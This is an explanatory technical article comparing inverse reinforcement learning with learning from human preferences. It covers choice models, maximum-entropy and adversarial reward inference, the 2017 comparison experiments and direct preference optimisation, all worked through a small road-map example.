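# Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences: where they coincide and where they diverge

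## What does each framework infer, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences both use evidence about a person to work out what goal a machine should pursue. Both express the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from what a person does, such as the routes a driver takes, while learning from human preferences infers it from which of two behaviours a person says is better. Preference learning is better known because of its use in chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all trained language models on people's judgements of competing answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

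Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a programmer, and an algorithm finds by trial and error some behaviour that earns a high reward. This works well for chess, where a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw covers the whole aim of the game. Most household tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores highly without doing what people want.

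### The decision process

Researchers on both sides describe a task as a Markov decision process. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, it has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state
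- a distribution over starting states
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number to the step from state s by action a to state s′
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.

A small road map illustrates the terms. From the start, a traveller can take a direct road to an exit, for a reward of 2, or a road to a junction, for a reward of 0. From the junction, a good road to an exit gives a reward of 3 and a poor one gives a reward of 1.

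| Route | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | none | 2 |
| Good (via the junction) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor (via the junction) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Following a policy from the start produces a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. Each of the three routes is a trajectory. A segment is a part of a trajectory, such as the stretch from the junction to the exit, or a short clip of a robot walking. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory or segment, with later rewards discounted:

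G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when behaviour never ends. On the road map, every route ends after one or two steps, so γ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return a traveller can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy. If the traveller tosses a coin at the junction, the junction has a value of 2, and so do both roads from the start. If the traveller always takes the good road at the junction, the junction and the road leading to it have a value of 3, while the direct road still has a value of 2.

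The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy achieves on average from that state. Under the best policy, the junction road has advantage 0 and the direct road −1; at the junction, the good road has 0 and the poor road −2. The junction road is the right choice although it gives no reward itself. A person's action therefore reflects the rewards they expect later as well as the reward of the current step, which is the main reason inference from behaviour is hard.

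### The two problems

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment. In the road map example, the observer has the map without the rewards, and a record of which way the demonstrator (the person being observed) went each morning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both the case where the observer knows the entire policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

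In learning from human preferences, the unknown is again R, and the data are pairs of trajectories or segments with a human judgement on each pair. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes the goal as inferring the same latent human reward that inverse reinforcement learning seeks, but from preferences instead of a human policy. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. In their experiments, the labeller watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could pick one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. The program recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded incomparable pairs.

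On the road map, a labeller supplies one data point by choosing the good route over the direct route, without travelling either. The learning machine usually produces the behaviour being compared, so the labeller does not need to be able to do the task.

The frameworks also differ in what the learner must know about the world. A comparison records both of the options the labeller saw, but a demonstration records only the option taken, so the learner needs a model of the environment to work out which other options were available and where they led. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call the set of options explicit for a comparison and implicit for a demonstration. They point out that an implicit set can be enormous, since nobody has to list the options and the person does the searching. But because nobody observes the set, the learner may get it wrong,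 which makes the inferred reward less accurate.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a trajectory is a complete response. The labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. The learned reward function, called a reward model, usually assigns a single number to the whole response rather than to each token.

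### The rule that connects choices to rewards

Neither kind of data tells us anything about a reward unless we assume a human model, a rule for how a reward function produces the observed behaviour or judgements. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option, but it handles inconsistent choices badly. Suppose the demonstrator takes the good route on thirty mornings and the direct route on ten. The rule can explain this only if the two routes are worth exactly the same, which ignores the fact that the demonstrator chose one three times as often as the other.

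Most work on both sides uses a softer rule. A person is Boltzmann-rational if they choose each option c from a choice set C with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(c) = exp(β · v(c)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

Here v(c) is the value of option c. For a route, this is its return. If an option can lead to several trajectories, v(c) is the expected return over them. The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other.

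With two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For two segments with returns G₁ and G₂,

P(1 over 2) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference in their returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Their version sets β to 1. It also leaves out discounting, which amounts to assuming that the labeller does not care when in the clip the rewards occur.

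On the road map with β = 1, a labeller prefers the good route to the direct one 73% of the time, and the good route to the poor one 88% of the time. At β = 3 those figures rise to 95% and 99.8%. A traveller with β = 1 who chooses among all three routes takes the good one 67% of the time, the direct one 24% and the poor one 9%. The odds of good against direct are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not the poor route is available. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made it an axiom of his theory of choice that adding or removing a third option does not change the relative odds of the other two.

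The options can also be single actions, in which case v is the action's advantage under the best policy and the rule gives a probability for each road at each fork. Using Q instead gives the same probabilities, because Q and the advantage differ by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state and cancels.

The Boltzmann-rational rule is used partly because it is convenient and has a long history in psychology and economics. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the assumption that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin ε of the best. To avoid assuming anything else about the person, they pick the distribution with the greatest entropy (the most spread-out one) that meets this condition. The result is the Boltzmann-rational rule, in which a larger ε gives a smaller β. This makes the rule a sensible default for someone whose errors have no known pattern,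 but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

### Where the two problems came from

Engineers studied the inverse problem first. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance criteria would make a given control law optimal, and answered the question completely for a narrow class: linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic losses. Others soon asked the same question about human operators at manual controls, assuming that the operator was optimising something. Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998, partly as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms, and found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then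 used the approach to learn tasks such as driving, where the driver trades off several aims and would struggle to specify how much weight each one gets.

Economists were estimating people's preferences from their decisions over time before inverse reinforcement learning researchers began doing something very similar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces this economic literature, known as dynamic discrete choice, to work from 1973 and 1987. The two fields independently arrived at the same exponential choice probabilities.

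The study of comparisons is older still and began in psychology. L. L. Thurstone's law of comparative judgement (1927) used people's judgements of pairs to place items on a scale, such as weights or statements about capital punishment. Ernst Zermelo described what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a way to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952. Reinforcement learning researchers began using comparisons in about 2011. Christiano and colleagues describe small early systems with four degrees of freedom and rewards that were linear in hand-coded features, and a 2012 system that used simulated feedback instead of human feedback.

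"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied learning from comparisons to neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and each experiment with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of labelling. About an hour of labelling taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. The paper describes its set-up as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a human and a robot play a game to maximise the human's reward. In this case, the human can only state preferences. OpenAI later applied comparisons to text, first for continuing and summarising passages and then for following instructions in InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

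### Why infer the reward at all?

An easier way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without inferring a reward. The policy can fail when the environment changes. If the good road closes, a clone that has learned to head for the junction still goes there and ends up on the poor road, with a return of 1. A machine that has the three payoffs recalculates and takes the direct road, for a return of 2. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a little more noise in the transitions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function stays the same. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say only that a reward can "in principle" transfer, because demonstrations in one environment are consistent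 with several rewards, some of which will mislead in the next.

Economists want the reward for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and it has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 study that estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Judging who would be better off required an estimate of people's preferences, which a copy of their existing behaviour could not provide. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and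 improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

Learning from comparisons is different because there may be no demonstration to copy. Someone may recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a many-jointed robot through one. The labeller could in theory score every step as the machine learns, but deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. A learned reward function provides the scores for most of that time, and in the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1% of the machine's interactions. Some preference-based methods skip the reward function and search directly for a policy that agrees with the comparisons.

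Cloning has one advantage over inferring a reward. It is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, and as Rawat and Rust note, it doesn't require assuming that the actions were good. Inferring a reward requires assuming how the person's choices depend on it, and a mistake in that assumption distorts the inferred reward.

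## How does each method turn its data into a reward function?

Once a researcher has chosen a human model, they search for the reward function that best fits the data. For comparisons of short clips, this is an ordinary statistical problem. Fitting a reward to recorded behaviour is harder, because a person's early actions depend on the rewards they can reach later. To check whether a candidate reward fits the record, a program usually has to work out how someone with that reward would have behaved, and repeat this for every candidate.

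### Linear constraints

The first algorithms, which Ng and Russell gave in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a demonstrator who never errs. In the simplest case the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, and the reward depends only on the current state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so what matters is where the actions lead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition. If a₁ is the action the demonstrator takes in state s, then for every other action a,

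Σ P(s′|s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states. The values V are a linear function of the rewards. With P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and I for the identity matrix, V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives one linear inequality in R for each state and each rejected action, which a standard linear-programming solver can handle.

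Too many rewards satisfy the inequalities. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, as Martin points out in a lecture on the method. The remedy was to prefer rewards that make the demonstrator's action beat the second-best one by a wide margin, while penalising large rewards and capping their size.

The road map shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the good route, and the rewards are attached to the roads. The data imply only that the junction road plus the good road is worth at least as much as the direct road, and that the good road is worth at least as much as the poor one. Suppose also that each reward must lie between −3 and 3, and that we maximise the sum of the two margins minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. With a penalty weight below 1, the solution gives 3 to the junction and good roads and −3 to the other two. Between 1 and 2, it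 gives 3 to the good road and 0 to the rest. Above 2, all four rewards are zero again. The true rewards are 0, 3, 2 and 1, and no penalty weight recovers them, although either non-zero solution would lead a machine to take the good route.

Because the observer already has the whole policy, it can compute V with a single matrix inversion, without searching for the best behaviour. It can't do this when it has only some recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that, for this case, Ng and Russell replaced the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the next car.

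### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng built on the weighted sum. If R = w · φ, where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights, then the expected return of a policy is w · μ. Here μ stands for the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. A machine can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants. The algorithm works as follows:

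1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded trajectories, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Run reinforcement learning with those weights to get a new policy, and add it to the list.
4. Stop when the margin is small enough; otherwise go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng showed that the loop ends after a few rounds with performance close to the demonstrator's, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward. The algorithm may never recover that reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights from step 2 as a classifier that tells the demonstrator apart from the machine's attempts so far.

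On the road map, suppose the demonstrator takes the good route on 67 mornings out of 100, the direct route on 24 and the poor one on 9. A machine that picks its route at random with those odds matches every feature count exactly, whatever the rewards on the roads. The algorithm's output is a similar mixture of the policies on its list. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* later showed how to convert this kind of mixture into a single policy with the same expected return.

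Margins also work poorly with human demonstrations. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that a margin treats the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features leave out things the person cared about. The methods that followed stopped assuming perfect choice and instead assigned a probability to each action.

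### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it on the demonstrator's actions. The likelihood of an action is the Boltzmann-rational probability with v(c) = Q(s, a), where Q is the value of the action if the person behaves perfectly from then on. There are too many possible reward functions to list, so the program samples them with a random walk. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, solves the decision process again to get the new Q, and keeps or rejects the change according to how well the new reward fits. The rewards it visits form a sample from the posterior distribution, which shows how uncertain the answer is. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to the single most probable reward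 under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, like the road map solution that put everything on the good road.

Using the perfect-behaviour Q makes the model slightly inconsistent, because it describes someone who errs now but expects never to err again. With the true rewards and β = 1, the model predicts the direct route 27% of the time, compared with 24% if the traveller chooses among whole routes. The direct route gains probability because it has no forks where the traveller could err. Rawat and Rust call this label bias, where routes with fewer branches get more probability even if their total rewards are equal.

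Ziebart and colleagues removed the bias by returning to feature counts. Many policies reproduce the demonstrator's counts, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w · φ), where φ is now summed along the trajectory. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights.

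The gradient for fitting the weights is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. A road's weight goes up if the demonstrator used it more than the model predicts, and down if they used it less. The table shows this update for the 100 mornings, with one feature for each of the three paying roads, all weights starting at zero and a step size of 1.

| Road | Observed share | Predicted at the start | Change in weight | Predicted after one step | Final weight | True reward |
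|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.34 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Direct | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Poor | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 1 |

The differences between the final weights match those between the true rewards almost exactly. The weights are all about 2 too low because every route uses exactly one of these roads, so adding the same amount to every weight changes no prediction.

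Chance outcomes complicate the method. The original version of 2008 measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness that the person did not choose. Take a road that pays 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, next to one that always pays 2. The expected returns are equal, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller should split evenly. Weighting trajectories by the exponential of their return predicts the gamble 79% of the time, because exp(4) is so large. The result is a model of someone who likes risk. Maximum causal entropy, the version of 2010, counts only the randomness in the person's choices and uses "soft" values:

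Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

At the junction, V is log(exp(3) + exp(1)) = 3.13, slightly more than the better road's reward of 3. Using this value instead of 3 gives the direct road a probability of 24% at the first fork and removes the label bias.

In each round, the algorithm makes a backward pass through the states to compute V and Q, then a forward pass to compute how often the resulting policy collects each feature, and then changes the weights. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the earlier version to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis. According to Rawat and Rust, the fitted model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes.

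### The planning problem inside the loop

Both passes require solving the decision process in full, and the weights may need hundreds of updates. According to Rawat and Rust, one step of policy iteration, a standard way to solve such a process, takes about |S|³ operations, where |S| is the number of states. A robot arm described by six continuous quantities, each divided into ten levels, has a million states, so one step would take around 10¹⁸ operations. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody has written down for a physical robot or a human conversation.

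Economists faced the same problem and found a way around part of it. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, without using a reward. Given those probabilities and a reward that is linear in K features, computing the values requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations, once, before the fitting starts. Ng and Russell got the same simplification by assuming a known policy. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward, and rarely visited states supply few observations for estimating them. Rawat and Rust also report a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop by using a different form of the value equation, with speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude.

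Machine learning researchers mostly kept the loop and reduced its computation by sampling. Guided cost learning, which Shkurti's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* attributes to Finn, Levine and Abbeel, replaces the hand-written features with a neural network. It estimates the expected half of the gradient from trajectories that a policy produces, reweighting them to correct for the difference between the policy's behavior and the behavior predicted by the current reward. Between reward updates, it trains the policy for only a few rounds of reinforcement learning instead of solving for it completely. The result is an explicit reward network, but the fitting doesn't separate the immediate reward for a step from the value of the state it leads to.

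Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce steps that D mistakes for the demonstrator's. This needs no transition probabilities, only samples. But it does not return a usable reward. The best possible discriminator depends on how often the demonstrator and the policy visit each state and action:

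D(s, a) = d_demonstrator(s, a) / (d_demonstrator(s, a) + d_policy(s, a)).

If the imitation succeeds, the two frequencies are equal and D is one half everywhere the demonstrator goes, so D provides no signal there for training a new machine. Before that point, D reflects the dynamics of the training environment as well as the demonstrator's aims.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, keeps the contest but restricts the form of the discriminator. Its central quantity is

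f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to capture the reward and h the value of being in a state. After training, the researcher keeps g and throws h away. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged "ant" had two legs disabled after training. The GAIL-trained policy failed completely, while the reward from AIRL let the ant learn a new crawling gait.

That test suited AIRL's assumptions. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the reward, up to a constant, only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. If rewards depend on actions, a change in h can cancel a change in g. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, avoided this problem in a study of people reading serialised fiction. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero, which determined h and therefore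 the reward for reading on. Zero is a reasonable assumption for a reader who closes an app, but many tasks have no action whose reward anyone knows in advance.

### Convexity and sample size

How many demonstrations does all this take, and can the program be sure of finding the best fit? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the most complete answer so far for the maximum-entropy family. They compare two ways of writing the objective. One maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. The other, which they call min-max inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best attainable score:

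minimise over R: [max over π of (expected return + entropy bonus)] − average return of the demonstrations.

This objective is convex if the reward is linear in its weights, since the first term is a maximum of linear functions and the second is linear. Any local minimum of a convex objective is also a global minimum, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best fit. The maximum likelihood objective is generally nonconvex when transitions are random.

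With unlimited data, the likelihood and min-max objectives have the same solutions. On a finite sample, they differ by a term that measures luck, which is the value of the state the demonstrator reached minus the value expected before the transition. Suppose a road leads half the time to a place worth 3 and half the time to a place worth 1, and the demonstrator reached the better place on nine of ten trips. Luck then averages 0.8 per trip instead of 0. The likelihood depends only on the decision to take the road, but the min-max objective also depends on everything that followed, so some of the luck ends up in its estimated reward. The gradient of the min-max objective is simply observed minus expected counts. Rawat and Rust present this as the gradient of the likelihood too, but on a finite sample that is guaranteed to be correct only if transitions are deterministic.

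For rewards that are linear in a set of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error of the min-max estimate shrinks at rate 1/n in the number of demonstrations n. This rate applies to the squared error in the weights, with more weight on directions that influence behaviour more, and to the excess divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the machine's. Earlier guarantees improved at 1/√n, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth took a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. If no reward in the class fits the demonstrator exactly, the result still holds, and the machine approaches the best one available. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, but n must pass a threshold and every direction in the weights must affect behaviour.

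A lower bound shows that no method can beat an error of order d/n when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. When transitions are random, the min-max estimate may do worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could reach the best rate in that case, but because the problem is nonconvex, nobody knows whether it can be solved in reasonable time, even for small tables of states. Their work is entirely theoretical, and they say experiments are still needed to show how the rates carry over to practice.

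Inverse reinforcement learning has a statistical advantage over behaviour cloning when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, as with a driver who has three or four aims and a different response to every traffic pattern. If d features describe the policy directly, behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate.

### Fitting comparisons

Comparisons need none of this machinery. For each pair, the program adds up the candidate reward along both segments, takes the difference, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labeller's answers,

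loss = −Σ log σ(G_preferred − G_other), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β set to 1.

If the reward is linear in features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' feature totals, and the loss is convex. Each comparison moves the weights towards the preferred segment's features, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite preference. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer the good route to the direct one, the fitted reward gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99, compared with a true gap of 1.

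The program tests a candidate reward by evaluating it once for each step in the two recorded segments. It doesn't need to work out the best behaviour or how one state leads to another. This depends on the labeller judging a segment by the rewards within it. If people judge segments partly by where they seem to be heading, the formula must include values, and computing those brings back the planning problem.

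Acting on a reward fitted to comparisons still requires planning, but the planning happens after the inference or alongside it, and a poorly trained policy does not make the likelihood of the comparisons wrong. In guided cost learning, by contrast, the gradient estimate depends on samples from the policy.

Each answer also carries little information. A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, whereas a demonstration contains an action at every step. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) calls this an important limitation of comparative feedback in robotics, where human time is expensive, and proposes having the robot choose the questions that are expected to provide the most information.

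### The loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once in their 2017 system. In the first, a policy acted in the environment and improved by reinforcement learning on the current reward estimate. The second took pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third fitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far, using the logistic loss, and the policy then trained on the new estimate.

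Later work kept several details of these experiments. The reward estimate was the average of an ensemble of networks, each fitted to a different random resampling of the answers. The program chose questions by drawing many candidate pairs and picking those for which the networks' predictions varied most. The model also allowed a 10% chance that the labeller answered at random. The Bradley-Terry formula alone implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the reward gap between two clips grows, but a tired person can press the wrong key even on an easy pair.

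The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true score hidden from the learner. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true score, whether the comparisons came from people or from a program using that score. For the Atari games, people supplied 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. On most games, training with human answers worked about as well as training with the program's, or slightly worse. On Enduro, a racing game, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently because labellers gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car before any points arrived. Training the backflip took 900 comparisons.

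In some tasks, choosing comparisons by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered much more. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the policy later produced behaviour that no labeller had seen, and the reward estimate for that behaviour was unreliable. A Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played very long rallies.

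### Language models and direct preference optimisation

The same loss trains reward models for chatbots. In the standard procedure that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which amounts to behaviour cloning. They then fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x, by the logistic loss on pairs of responses. Finally they train the language model to maximise

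E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model π has moved from the fine-tuned model π_ref, and λ sets how much that movement costs. Demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, Zeng and colleagues note, and the added training on preferences typically gives better models than demonstrations alone, partly because it lets a model find responses better than any in the demonstration data.

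For text, the planning problem has a solution that fits on one line. Generating text involves no chance apart from the model's own choices, and the reward covers the response as a whole. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

which is the Boltzmann-rational rule with inverse temperature 1/λ, tilted towards responses that π_ref already favours. The obstacle is Z(x), the sum of the numerator over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ responses of just ten tokens. Developers therefore approximate the best policy by reinforcement learning, which means generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, round after round.

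Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and this last stage. Its derivation starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − λ log(π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)).

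Substituting the right-hand side into the logistic loss, with the model under training in place of π*, gives a loss that depends only on language models' probabilities. Suppose λ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first response is two thirds. If labellers prefer it more than two thirds of the time, training increases the difference.

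DPO still has a reward function, which is λ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The substitution is exact only if the language model is flexible enough to represent the best policy for any reward. DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons and generates no new outputs, so it lacks the new comparisons that kept the 2017 system from learning the wrong behavior.

A similar substitution works for demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to min-max inverse reinforcement learning if the candidate rewards are logarithms of policies, R(s, a) = log π(a|s). The soft value of every state is then zero, so no planning is needed. But such a reward already includes the consequences of each action in the demonstrator's environment, so if the transition probabilities change while the available actions stay the same,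 soft planning with this reward still returns the cloned policy.

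## When are the two the same inference?

A demonstration and a comparison are both choices. The demonstrator picks one trajectory from all those available, and the labeller picks one from two. If both people choose by the same exponential rule and value the options in the same way, the reward that explains one kind of data also explains the other. The two likelihoods then differ only in which options appear in the denominator. These conditions rest on several assumptions, some of which fail in ordinary problems.

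### One rule for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues call their general scheme reward-rational choice. It combines a choice set C, as before, with a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. We need the grounding function because rewards apply to behaviour, and people often choose things that are not behaviour. For example, someone who tells a robot to keep away from the water has chosen a sentence, and we can assign that sentence a return only once we know which trajectories it stands for. The scheme then applies the Boltzmann-rational rule, with v(c) now the expected return under ψ(c).

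For demonstrations and comparisons the grounding is trivial, since each option is already a trajectory. Other kinds of feedback take more thought.

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Compares | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Switches a robot off, or lets it run | "Off" or nothing | Standing still from now on, or the trajectory the robot had planned |
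| Gives an instruction | All the instructions in use | An even mixture of the trajectories that fit the instruction |
| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

The scheme also shows why a demonstration can rule out more rewards than a comparison. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug, and the unknowns are the weights that the reward gives to walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose the person never errs. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal eliminates the rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also eliminates the rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A demonstration sets a boundary in the space of possible rewards for every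 path the person did not choose, while a comparison sets only one.

The same act can count as either kind of evidence, depending on which alternatives the researcher assumes the person was choosing from. If a person improves a robot's trajectory, the improved version can be treated as a demonstration, as in a 2015 method, which implies that the person could hardly have done better with any other trajectory. Jeon and colleagues point out that one can also treat it as a comparison, which implies only that the improved version is better than the original.

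### From one likelihood to the other

A traveller on the road map who chooses among whole routes with β = 1 takes the good route with probability 0.665, the direct one with 0.245 and the poor one with 0.090. On mornings when the traveller takes either the good route or the direct one, the good route's share is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller with β = 1 prefers the good route to the direct one.

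The same step works for any two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂:

P(1) / (P(1) + P(2)) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The sum over all trajectories divides every term on the left, so it cancels. This reflects Luce's axiom that a third option does not change the odds between the other two, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without it, a person's choices from a long menu would not determine how they choose from a short one.

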